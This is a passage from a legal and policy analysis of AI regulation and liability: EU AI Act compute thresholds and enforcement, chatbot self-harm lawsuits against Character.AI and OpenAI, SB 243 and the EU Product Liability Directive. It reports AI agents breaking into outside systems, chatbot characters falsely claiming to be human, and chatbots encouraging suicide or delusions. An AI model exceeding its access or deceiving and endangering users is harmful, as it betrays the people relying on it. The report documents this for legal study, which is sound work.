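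The weakness is that developers keep learning to get more from the same computation. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had used fewer than 10^26 training operations, in many cases considerably fewer. Algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities. According to an account of the article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in a single training run, even if it did nothing to slow its own research.

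The 10^26 threshold matters most in the United States, where California and New York use it to decide which developers their safety laws cover. Since June 2026 Anthropic has been asking legislators to lower it to the EU's figure of 10^25 for large developers. The EU's negotiators made that tenfold cut in December 2023, and it has mattered a good deal. A model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations is under the American threshold but well over the European one. If the negotiators had kept the Spanish figure of 10^26, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would fall below the threshold for the presumption.

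It is less clear how long the European threshold of 10^25 operations will remain useful. "Considerably fewer" than 10^26 could mean 5 × 10^25, or it could mean less than 10^25. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 9 × 10^25 operations today would then take 10^25 in two years, and slightly less a month later. Developers would probably use much of the saving to train stronger models, keeping their best ones above the threshold. But Kaplan expects much of a developer's computing power to go into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model is rewarded for good answers. On this view, compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, but the total used in one training run has become a poor guide to what the model can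 do.

Some of the alarm goes too far. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models leaves room for the largest ones, Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26. If so, the threshold still covers the largest models but misses cheaper ones that are nearly as good and that many more people use.

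Kaplan was mainly writing about a rival measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on it. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it misses everything that reinforcement learning adds. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had practically the same loss of 0.279, yet they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

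The EU's measure avoids that mistake because the Commission counts the computation used in reinforcement learning as well as in pretraining. It is also harder to manipulate. Kaplan points out that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, since customers never see the number. To lower its compute figure, a developer would have to train with less computation or keep false records. However, the compute figure does not capture improvements in algorithms, which Kaplan's evidence suggests are now the main thing to measure.

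The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, based on a direct judgment of their capability. This requires staff who can test models. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. As the presumption gets worse at identifying capable models, the unit has to identify more of them itself.

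### Enforcement since August 2026

The general-purpose duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the legislators delayed enforcement by a year. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not have to wait for an injury or prove that one happened.

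The AI Office used the first of these powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent formal requests to providers on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, had found the office very cooperative until then. The requests showed that it now expected providers to have worked out whether their models counted as general-purpose or systemic-risk, written the documentation, and either signed the Code or complied in another way. It also asked providers of systemic-risk models about their additional duties.

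More than thirty companies received requests for information under the AI Act, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and went especially to providers that had stayed out of the voluntary talks or had not published a summary of their training content. A false or misleading answer can itself lead to a fine.

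A few days after the Commission confirmed the requests, journalists asked what it would do about OpenAI's agents, which had broken into outside systems over the summer. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied on 11 September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) that a recall is the harshest measure in the Act and that the Commission had not publicly linked it to specific incidents before. A recall makes sense for a model that people reach through its maker's servers, since the maker can switch it off, but it would have much less effect on a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

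The incidents also exposed a gap in what the Commission knew. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, one of the MEPs who steered the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face from a company blog post. Benifei wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The office has since opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. These channels matter for unforeseen capabilities because customers and employees are often the first to notice odd behaviour.

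### The high-risk rules slip

The rules for high-risk systems, the main targets of the Commission's April 2021 proposal, are further behind. The rules for stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, more than six and a half years after the proposal. For AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts or medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

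The technical standards for the Act are late. The Act requires, for example, an "appropriate" level of accuracy and "sufficiently" representative data, and legislators left it to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to turn such words into tests that an engineer can run. A provider that follows the standards is presumed to comply with the Act, as is the case for consumer goods. The Commission requested the standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the committees missed that date by a wide margin.

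The case for waiting is reasonable. Without standards, each company has to guess what "appropriate" means, and guessing is cheaper for a corporation with a legal department than for a start-up. The bodies that assess some systems before sale would also have nothing to check them against. But the delay shows that a conformity rule of this kind depends on a second round of rule-making after the legislature votes. Volunteers from industry do most of that work, on committees that include companies that benefit from delay, and the legislature can do little to hurry them.

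Bans do not depend on standards. The Act's original list of forbidden practices took effect in February 2025, six months after the law entered into force, with no standards in place. Legislators added sexual deepfake tools to the list in the Digital Omnibus, which also postponed the high-risk rules, and gave companies about five months to comply. A ban that names its target can start as soon as politicians want it to, but such bans are not always quick, and Britain's offence on CSAM generators has not yet come into force.

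Because of the delay, the Act's main requirements for software with a clear intended purpose, the kind it was built for, will not apply until the end of 2027. General-purpose models, which did not fit the original scheme, have been subject to enforcement since August 2026. The model rules could start first because legislators let providers rely on the Code of Practice until harmonised standards exist, and experts wrote the Code in under a year. They did so partly by asking companies to describe and justify their own methods where a standard would prescribe a test. This makes the Code easier to adapt when a model does something new, but harder to enforce against a company whose justification is poor.

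National governments are also behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, reportedly only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single contact point for supervising AI systems. Those authorities will be responsible for most high-risk systems, so even if the standards had been ready on time, many countries would have had nobody prepared to apply them.

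## Chatbots and self-harm: product liability suits against Character.AI and OpenAI

In the United States, the law on chatbots and self-harm began with claims for compensation, which the EU AI Act does not provide for. In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued the makers of Character.AI, an app for talking to artificial characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. At the time, no American statute specified what a chatbot must do when a user talks about suicide. New York's duties for companion chatbots took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. The best argument for liability rules is that families could sue under ordinary tort law before any legislature had addressed the harm.

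California, like many other states, has long made it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. That law came close to covering chatbots, but a prosecutor has to prove intent, and a company that releases a chatbot for general conversation has no particular user in mind.

### How a plaintiff proves a defective design

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and courts use two main tests for a design defect. The consumer-expectations test comes from a 1965 restatement of tort law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers. A design fails if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. For example, a jury can find that a ladder that folds under a person of normal weight fails the test without hearing from an engineer.

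The risk-utility test weighs the dangers of a design against its benefits. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, the plaintiff must show that the maker could have reduced a foreseeable risk by using a reasonable alternative design at an acceptable cost.

States choose between these tests or mix them. Florida's Supreme Court kept the consumer-expectations test in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) and refused to make every plaintiff propose an alternative design. California has let plaintiffs use either test since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). If a California plaintiff uses the risk-utility test and shows that the design caused her injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

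In a failure-to-warn claim, the plaintiff argues that the maker should have warned users about a danger it knew of or could have known of, and that a warning would have changed what happened. The claim does not challenge the product's design.

The choice of test matters for unforeseen capabilities. The consumer-expectations test depends on what users expected, so in principle the maker's ignorance is no excuse, and California's risk-utility test lets the jury use hindsight. The 1998 restatement covers only foreseeable risks. A chatbot that behaves in a way nobody predicted could therefore be defective in Florida but not in a state that follows the restatement.

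According to Garcia's complaint, many characters insisted that they were real people and denied being chatbots when users asked. Under the consumer-expectations test, her lawyers could argue that parents do not expect an app rated for ages twelve and over, as this one was until August 2024, to tell a child that a machine is a person. The company could answer that anyone who opens an app full of celebrities and television characters knows it is fiction. It is hard to say what an ordinary consumer expects of a product that hardly existed two years earlier.

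Under the risk-utility test, the alternative design is a character that steps out of its role whenever a user sincerely asks whether it is human or mentions suicide. This would make the stories a little less absorbing, which matters to an entertainment company but is minor compared with a child's death. The design is easy to describe but harder to build well, because the model has to distinguish sincere questions from role-play, and it may usually do so correctly but still fail with a user in danger.

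Causation would be the hardest element to prove under either test. An expert could feed the boy's messages to a modified model and show the jury its different replies, but nobody can show how he would have responded to them.

The obvious remedy for a failure to warn is a notice to parents when a child downloads the app. In Florida, a failure-to-warn claim fails if the parent would not have read the notice or already knew of the danger.

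### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III started using Character.AI in April 2023. According to his mother's complaint, he became dependent on conversations, some of them sexual, with characters modelled on a television series, and grew withdrawn. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app. He died in February 2024, shortly after a last exchange with one of the characters.

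Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Both founders had worked at Google before starting the company, and they returned there in August 2024. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida mostly refused.

Conway decided no facts because, as The Dispatch explains, a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that all the plaintiff's allegations are true and considers only whether she could win if they were. Garcia never had to prove that the app was defective or caused her son's death, and the company never had to answer her evidence.

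The defendants' main product-liability argument was that Character.AI is a service rather than a product. Conway noted that courts generally do not treat ideas, images or words as products. Judges had rejected claims that a violent video game or a Dungeons & Dragons book was a defective product, because the alleged harm came from what the work expressed. But a Florida trial court had treated the ride-hailing app Lyft as a product when a person hit by a Lyft driver alleged that the app's design had distracted the driver. That claim was about how the app worked rather than any ideas it expressed.

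Conway applied the same distinction to the chatbot. Garcia complained about what the characters said about sex and suicide. She also complained that the app did not check users' ages, had no way to report a problem, did not let users exclude indecent content, and gave its characters human mannerisms such as stuttering. Conway held that Character.AI is a product so far as the claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app."

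This distinction is clear for some features and hard to apply to others. An age check is clearly design. A chatbot's remark about suicide looks like expression, but it results from training, which is a series of design decisions. The stutter is both design and expression, because the company chose it and the user encounters it as words. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible" because of the alleged design defects. Under that reasoning, almost anything a chatbot writes could count as a result of its design, and the exception for ideas would cover very little. An appeals court might draw the line more tightly, for instance by allowing only claims about features that can be described without quoting the conversation.

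Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes the ruling as extending to chatbots the design-centred reasoning that courts had already used for social media platforms. The title of the law firm Morrison Foerster's note on the ruling, *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, is less precise and overstates what Conway decided.

The defendants also argued that the First Amendment barred every claim because users have a right to receive what the characters say. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but said she was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output is speech. The defendants had compared the characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but had not explained why words strung together by a language model express anything. Conway drew on a 2024 opinion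 in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves a decision to an AI model.

She did not hold that chatbot output is unprotected. The company could have raised the question again once the evidence had been gathered, and the argument might succeed in another case. A user who asks a chatbot for the arguments against a war is plainly receiving ideas, whoever or whatever wrote them. If courts treat chatbot output as protected speech, the suits over age checks and reporting tools would probably survive, but the suits over what the chatbot wrote could well fail.

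The defendants did not invoke Section 230. Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let the claims for negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices go ahead. She also allowed Garcia's claim that the company was negligent because it had broken a harm-category rule, a Florida criminal statute against simulating sexual activity online with a child under 16.

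The defendants argued against the negligence claim that they owed the boy no duty. Conway answered that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it has a duty to reduce it, and that the complaint repeatedly alleged that the defendants knew of the risk. Garcia alleges that in 2021 Google refused to release the founders' earlier chatbot, citing its safety policies, and that Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a chatbot's words. If that is right, engineers foresaw this harm about three years before legislators considered it.

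In January 2026 Character.AI agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a republished CNN report. The parties did not publish the terms. The settlement came less than two years after the boy's death and left the case's legal questions open. No jury considered whether the app was defective, no appeals court reviewed Conway's distinction between design and ideas, and a trial judge's opinion does not bind other judges.

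In response to the suits, Character.AI added pop-ups that direct users to mental health resources. It also stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters, allowing them only to create stories or videos. The company announced this restriction in October 2025, before California's statute took effect. The restriction also took the app's main function away from teenagers who had used it without trouble.

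### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the California cases

Unlike Character.AI, which was built for companionship, ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant. Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old from California, started using it for schoolwork. He died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. They allege that the chatbot became his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. Their claims include design defect and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence, as well as unfair business practices and wrongful death.

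OpenAI answered in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), it called the death a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT had caused it. The company said Adam had told the chatbot that he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. It also blamed misuse and unforeseeable use, since its terms forbid users to seek help with self-harm.

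The causation defence is serious. California law does not require the chatbot to have been the only cause, but his parents must show that it was a substantial one, and a history of suicidal thoughts makes that harder to prove.

The argument about unforeseeable use is much weaker, and OpenAI's own evidence undermines it, because a company whose chatbot refers suicidal users to help has foreseen that they will talk to it. The more than 100 referrals could help either side. OpenAI can present them as a safeguard that worked as intended. The parents can reply that the system detected the danger each time and still continued the conversation, which suggests an alternative design that would end the conversation or alert a parent.

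Other families and users sued in several California counties. At the end of January 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court ordered these cases coordinated as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), California coordinated proceeding number 5431. Each plaintiff keeps her own claim, but one judge handles shared questions, such as which internal documents OpenAI has to hand over. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases and reports that one plaintiffs' lawyer objected. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 and reports that Murphy stayed them until the court assigned a trial judge.

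Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, describes the cases in its *Case Update* as arising from one model, GPT-4o. This focus helps the plaintiffs because it would be difficult to argue that chatbots in general are dangerous. Lawyers can instead compare GPT-4o with earlier and later versions, which are evidence of an alternative design.

The proceeding has no reported ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product or was defective, and no public trial date, but it is growing more important as lawyers file more suits. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports that a mother sued in 2026 over her daughter's suicide, which she blames on the chatbot's design. On 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

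The harms alleged in these cases extend beyond self-harm by teenagers. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT endorsed suicidal thoughts, gave people information about how to harm themselves, reinforced delusions and contributed to users' psychological decline. In one of the coordinated cases, a man killed his mother and then himself, and her estate sued in state court. She was not the person using the chatbot, but courts in many states let injured bystanders bring product claims.

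The man's own estate filed a separate federal suit, which blames ChatGPT for driving him to both acts. In April 2026 a federal judge let it proceed alongside the state case because he doubted that the state case would resolve everything, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* (2025). OpenAI therefore has to defend its conduct towards the same man in two courts, which could reach different results.

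A chatbot developer can more plausibly argue that it could not foresee the harm when the victim was not the user. A woman has sued OpenAI over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. The company replied that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is more plausible here than in a case where the user discussed suicide with the chatbot for months, though it depends on what the gunman typed.

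### The states sue under consumer-protection law

Families were not the only plaintiffs. In January 2026 Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies, the first such suit by a state, and Florida has since sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The suits over chatbots' effects on users rest mainly on consumer-protection law, which forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. (Other suits, over OpenAI agents that broke into outside systems and over the sexualised images made with xAI's Grok, raise different questions.)

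State attorneys general who sue under consumer-protection law avoid several of the obstacles that families face. The law covers services as well as goods, so nobody needs to decide whether a chatbot is a product. The state generally needs to prove only that the company misled the public or treated it unfairly, not that the chatbot caused a particular death. Garcia, by contrast, had to allege in her own deception claim that the deceptive practice had harmed her son, and Conway accepted her allegation that he believed the characters were real.

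The First Amendment is also less of a problem for the states, because it does not protect misleading advertising and their complaint is about how Character Technologies sold its app. In October 2026 a coalition of attorneys general told a court that the company had marketed the app as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Such a claim depends far more on the company's advertisements and internal records than on one teenager's state of mind.

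Kentucky can ask for penalties of up to $2,000 for each wilful violation. If a court counted each of 10,000 children's accounts as a violation, the total could reach $20 million. Unlike damages, the penalties would go to the state and not to the families. A court can also order the company to change the product, which an award of damages cannot do.

The weakness is that the law addresses deception and unfairness, and a chatbot can be dangerous while being honest about what it is. If it reminded a user in every message that it was a machine and then agreed that his life was worthless, the state would struggle to call that deception. It would have to argue that the practice was unfair, a vaguer standard that gives a company less guidance on what it should have done.

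### When the maker cannot pay

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that the company cited high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The lawsuits were probably not the main cause. According to 404 Media's figures from the chief executive's declaration, the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff between January and August 2026, or about $9.5 million a month. Its best month ever had brought in $5.3 million.

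The bankruptcy filing automatically halts private lawsuits against the company. People with unsettled injury claims become unsecured creditors, who are paid after lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy itself. Federal law makes an exception to the halt for governments enforcing their police and regulatory powers, but not for the families. A state can therefore continue a suit to change the company's conduct, though it cannot simply collect a fine.

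The company reported assets of between $50 million and $100 million. It announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the app, the brand and the AI models at a December auction with a bid of over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims the company holds. Together the bids equal about six months of the company's recent losses. The bankruptcy court scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December 2026.

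The app will probably outlive the company that owes the compensation. The company is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed in November also requires, before the sale closes, a court order finding the buyer not liable for "any user interactions", as *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports. A person whom the chatbot harmed in September would then have a claim against a company with almost no assets, while the new owner ran the same models without liability for that harm.

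Without this rule, buyers would offer less or stay away, leaving a smaller sum for creditors, including injured users. But the rule weakens the argument that liability makes companies careful. A start-up that spends other people's money and expects either to become very valuable or to fail has little to fear from damages that would fall due only after it failed.

Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia tried to protect users by setting nine conditions for the sale of Character.AI. The company left all nine out of its standard sale contract, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). The signed version added promises about user consent, age checks and minors, but these expire when the sale closes. The contract does not commit the buyer to any safety rules after that date, though the company says it will maintain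 the app's safety standards. The accounts of users under 18 will not transfer to the buyer.

When a product's maker cannot pay, claimants look for someone else to sue. In *Garcia* that was Google, which had made a $2.7 billion licensing deal with Character Technologies. Judge Conway let two theories against Google go forward. The first was that Google made a component of the app, since Garcia alleged that it had contributed technology to the app's model and helped integrate it. Publishing similar technology that others could copy would not have been enough. The second was that Google had knowingly assisted Character Technologies by supplying specialised computing power.

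This could be important for general-purpose models, because many chatbot companies do not train their own. Character Technologies told the bankruptcy court that it had saved money by adapting open-weight models, which anyone can download. If such a chatbot harms someone and the company that runs it collapses, the next defendant is the developer of the underlying model, which may not know the app exists. Under Conway's reasoning, the developer's liability would depend on whether its component was defective or how closely it had helped with the integration. A developer that only published the model's weights would have a good defence to the second theory, so claimants would have to prove a defect in the model itself.

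Most countries deal with the same problem on the roads by requiring drivers to carry liability insurance, but chatbot companies in the United States have no comparable duty.

### Statutes that name the harm

California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, was one of the first laws to explicitly address this harm. It covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Bots used only for customer service are exempt. The definition depends on what a system can do, not how its maker describes it, so it arguably covers ChatGPT as well as Character.AI.

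The company that runs the chatbot must have and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to a crisis service. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them that they are talking to an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them. From July 2027, companies must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

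SB 243 combines both approaches. It names a harm, as the TAKE IT DOWN Act does, but requires a safety procedure, much as a conformity rule does. Injured users can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. They must still show that the violation injured them, but a missing protocol is much easier to prove than a defective design. The statute leaves other legal duties in place, so families can sue under both it and product law.

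The law has gaps when applied to the cases that prompted it. Garcia alleged that Character.AI did not check ages, and the extra protections for children apply only when the company knows that the user is a child. OpenAI says its chatbot referred Adam Raine to help more than 100 times, so a company could meet the most concrete part of the protocol while its chatbot still had the kind of conversations his parents complain of. The protocol also does not have to address delusions, which are central to several of the coordinated California cases. Legislators addressed the harm they had heard about, but by the time the law took effect plaintiffs were already alleging another, and they did not need a new statute to sue under a liability rule.

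In the same session, California also passed AB 316, which bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

In September 2025 Garcia (2025) told a Senate committee that the chatbots' memory captures "a psychiatric profile of our kids". Later that month Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act. It would declare AI systems to be products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers under federal law for defective design, failure to warn and breach of warranty. A deployer would be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it.

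The bill would prevent courts from dismissing a claim on the ground that a chatbot is a service, an issue that took up much of the argument in *Garcia*. It could not settle the First Amendment question, since Congress cannot override a constitutional protection by statute. A federal right to sue also would not help claimants against an insolvent company. The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and Congress has not passed it.

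## The EU's new Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) defines "product" to include software. It replaces a 1985 directive whose drafters were thinking of physical goods. Under the new definition, the *Garcia* defendants' argument that a chatbot is a service should fail in the European Union for chatbots released from 9 December 2026.

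The new rules cover products that a company first puts on the EU market, or first puts into service, after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal originally printed "after 9 December". Because the old directive covers only products released before 9 December, neither directive would have covered a product released on that day. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

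Models already on sale stay under the 1985 rules, but later changes may bring them under the new directive. According to its preamble, a product counts as newly released when an update or an AI system's continuous learning substantially modifies it. Where product-safety law has no test of its own, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new, different or greater hazard.

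### Software, information and the people who answer for them

Under the directive, software is a product whether it is installed on a phone or runs on the maker's servers, and whether a business charges for it or supplies it free. The preamble mentions AI systems by name, and under it courts should treat an AI system's provider as a manufacturer.

The directive's drafters also wrote that "information" is not a product, and gave e-books, media files and bare source code as examples. This could matter a great deal for chatbots, whose output is mostly text. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar question in *VI v Krone-Verlag* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had mistakenly advised applying a horseradish poultice for hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice injured her skin. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service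 separate from the printed paper.

The maker of a medical chatbot could argue that, like the newspaper, it only gave advice. That comparison is probably wrong, because a column exists before anybody prints it, whereas a chatbot's reply results from running the software, and the preamble describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution". If courts accepted the comparison, most injuries that chatbots cause by what they write would fall outside the directive. The legislators can hardly have wanted that, though they may have been thinking mainly of AI in cars and medical devices. Judge Conway's distinction between an app and the ideas expressed in it raises the same difficulty.

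An injured person can sue the manufacturer, which means whoever develops the product or sells it under their own name. A company that puts its brand on an assistant built on somebody else's model is a manufacturer. The injured person can also sue the maker of a defective component, and a model inside an app is a component even if the app connects to it only over the internet. If the maker is outside the EU, as most of the largest model developers are, the injured person can sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

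A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it to others also counts as a manufacturer. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian blogger who builds his own software, expects this rule to apply to people who rework an open-source project and sell the result. A firm that retrains a downloadable model for a new purpose could also count as a manufacturer.

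Companies liable for the same damage are jointly liable, so the injured person can collect the full sum from any of them that can pay, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. Contracts and national laws may not cap this compensation. These rules would help users of an app like Character.AI, whose owner filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, if they could show that another company's model was defective. If no liable company is solvent, member states may set up compensation schemes, "preferably not funded by public revenue".

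### How a court judges the defect

Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This standard resembles the consumer-expectations test in some American states. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users.

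The judge must also consider how any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release affects the product. A company cannot defend itself simply by arguing that its assistant was safe at launch and learned dangerous behavior from its users.

Makers could traditionally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product left their hands. The new directive keeps this defence except when the defect comes from software, an update, or the lack of a necessary safety update, provided that these were within the maker's control. The maker keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers is therefore responsible for the chatbot's state on the day it causes harm. The position is less clear for a downloaded model. Its developer can publish a corrected version but cannot install it on users' computers, and the preamble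 excuses a maker when the owner fails to install an update.

Under the preamble, a maker cannot escape liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects", so a notice under every reply that the chatbot can make mistakes will not make a dangerous chatbot safe. The release of a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective. Lawyers in the California cases can point to the versions before and after GPT-4o as alternative designs, but a European claimant would need more than that comparison.

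Compensation covers death and personal injury, damage to property, and lost or corrupted data. Only natural persons can claim. The directive excludes property used exclusively for work. It also excludes any data used for work, even if the owner uses it privately too, because the legislators feared too many lawsuits. If an AI agent wiped a wedding photographer's laptop, she could claim for her holiday pictures but not for her clients' wedding photos. The directive removes the old €500 threshold for property damage, as Januschewsky notes. Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and whom to sue. Their rights normally expire ten years after the product's release.

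### Evidence and presumptions

A patient who sues a software company knows little beyond what appeared on her screen. Once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the directive requires the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The company may have to compile new documents from its records, and the court can require it to present them in a form that a layperson understands. The court can also protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who attends a hearing.

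American litigants would find most of this disclosure duty familiar, but many European courts have never ordered disclosure on this scale. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Belgium's government has acknowledged that the duty goes beyond the country's existing rules on producing documents.

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the court sometimes presumes the defect or the causal link unless the company proves otherwise. It presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage, as when a glass bottle explodes in ordinary use. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is typical of such a defect.

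The presumption about safety requirements makes a breach of a conformity rule evidence in a liability case. For example, a maker that left out a logging function required by safety law starts the lawsuit at a disadvantage. It is uncertain which parts of the AI Act will count as such requirements. The risk-management duties for high-risk systems look like they are intended to prevent injury, but they will not apply until December 2027. The duty to publish a summary of a model's training content clearly has a different purpose.

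The court must also presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but, even after disclosure, still faces excessive difficulties in proving it because of technical complexity. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of a technology that may cause such difficulties, and adds that the claimant doesn't have to explain the AI system's characteristics. Showing that a defect or causal link is likely is easier than meeting the high degree of probability that national courts often require.

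### A medical app with a known flaw

Suppose a firm in Hamburg sells an app that answers questions about medicines, built on an American developer's general-purpose model. Patients with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and taking it every day can kill them. Researchers have published a test in which the model sometimes gives the weekly dose as a daily one. A patient asks the app, follows its answer and ends up in hospital.

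She sues both companies. Her injury is covered. If the court treats the answer as the software's behaviour rather than as information, the defect is not hard to show, because the public can expect a medicines app not to recommend a lethal dose. A disclaimer in the terms that the app does not give medical advice would not protect the firm from liability. Both companies would probably have to disclose their test results. Since her illness is typical of an overdose, the court would presume that the wrong dose caused it. Because the researchers had published the flaw, neither company can argue that it was undiscoverable, even if nobody at either company read the paper.

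The developer's terms forbid medical use. That clause cannot limit the patient's rights, but it may help the developer argue that the model itself was not defective, because people expect less of a general-purpose model than of a medicines app. The developer also escapes liability if it proves that the defect is attributable to the app's design, for example because the Hamburg firm told the model to answer without mentioning uncertainty. If these arguments fail, the patient can collect from either company. If she ignored the pharmacist's label on the packet, the court may reduce her award because she was partly at fault.

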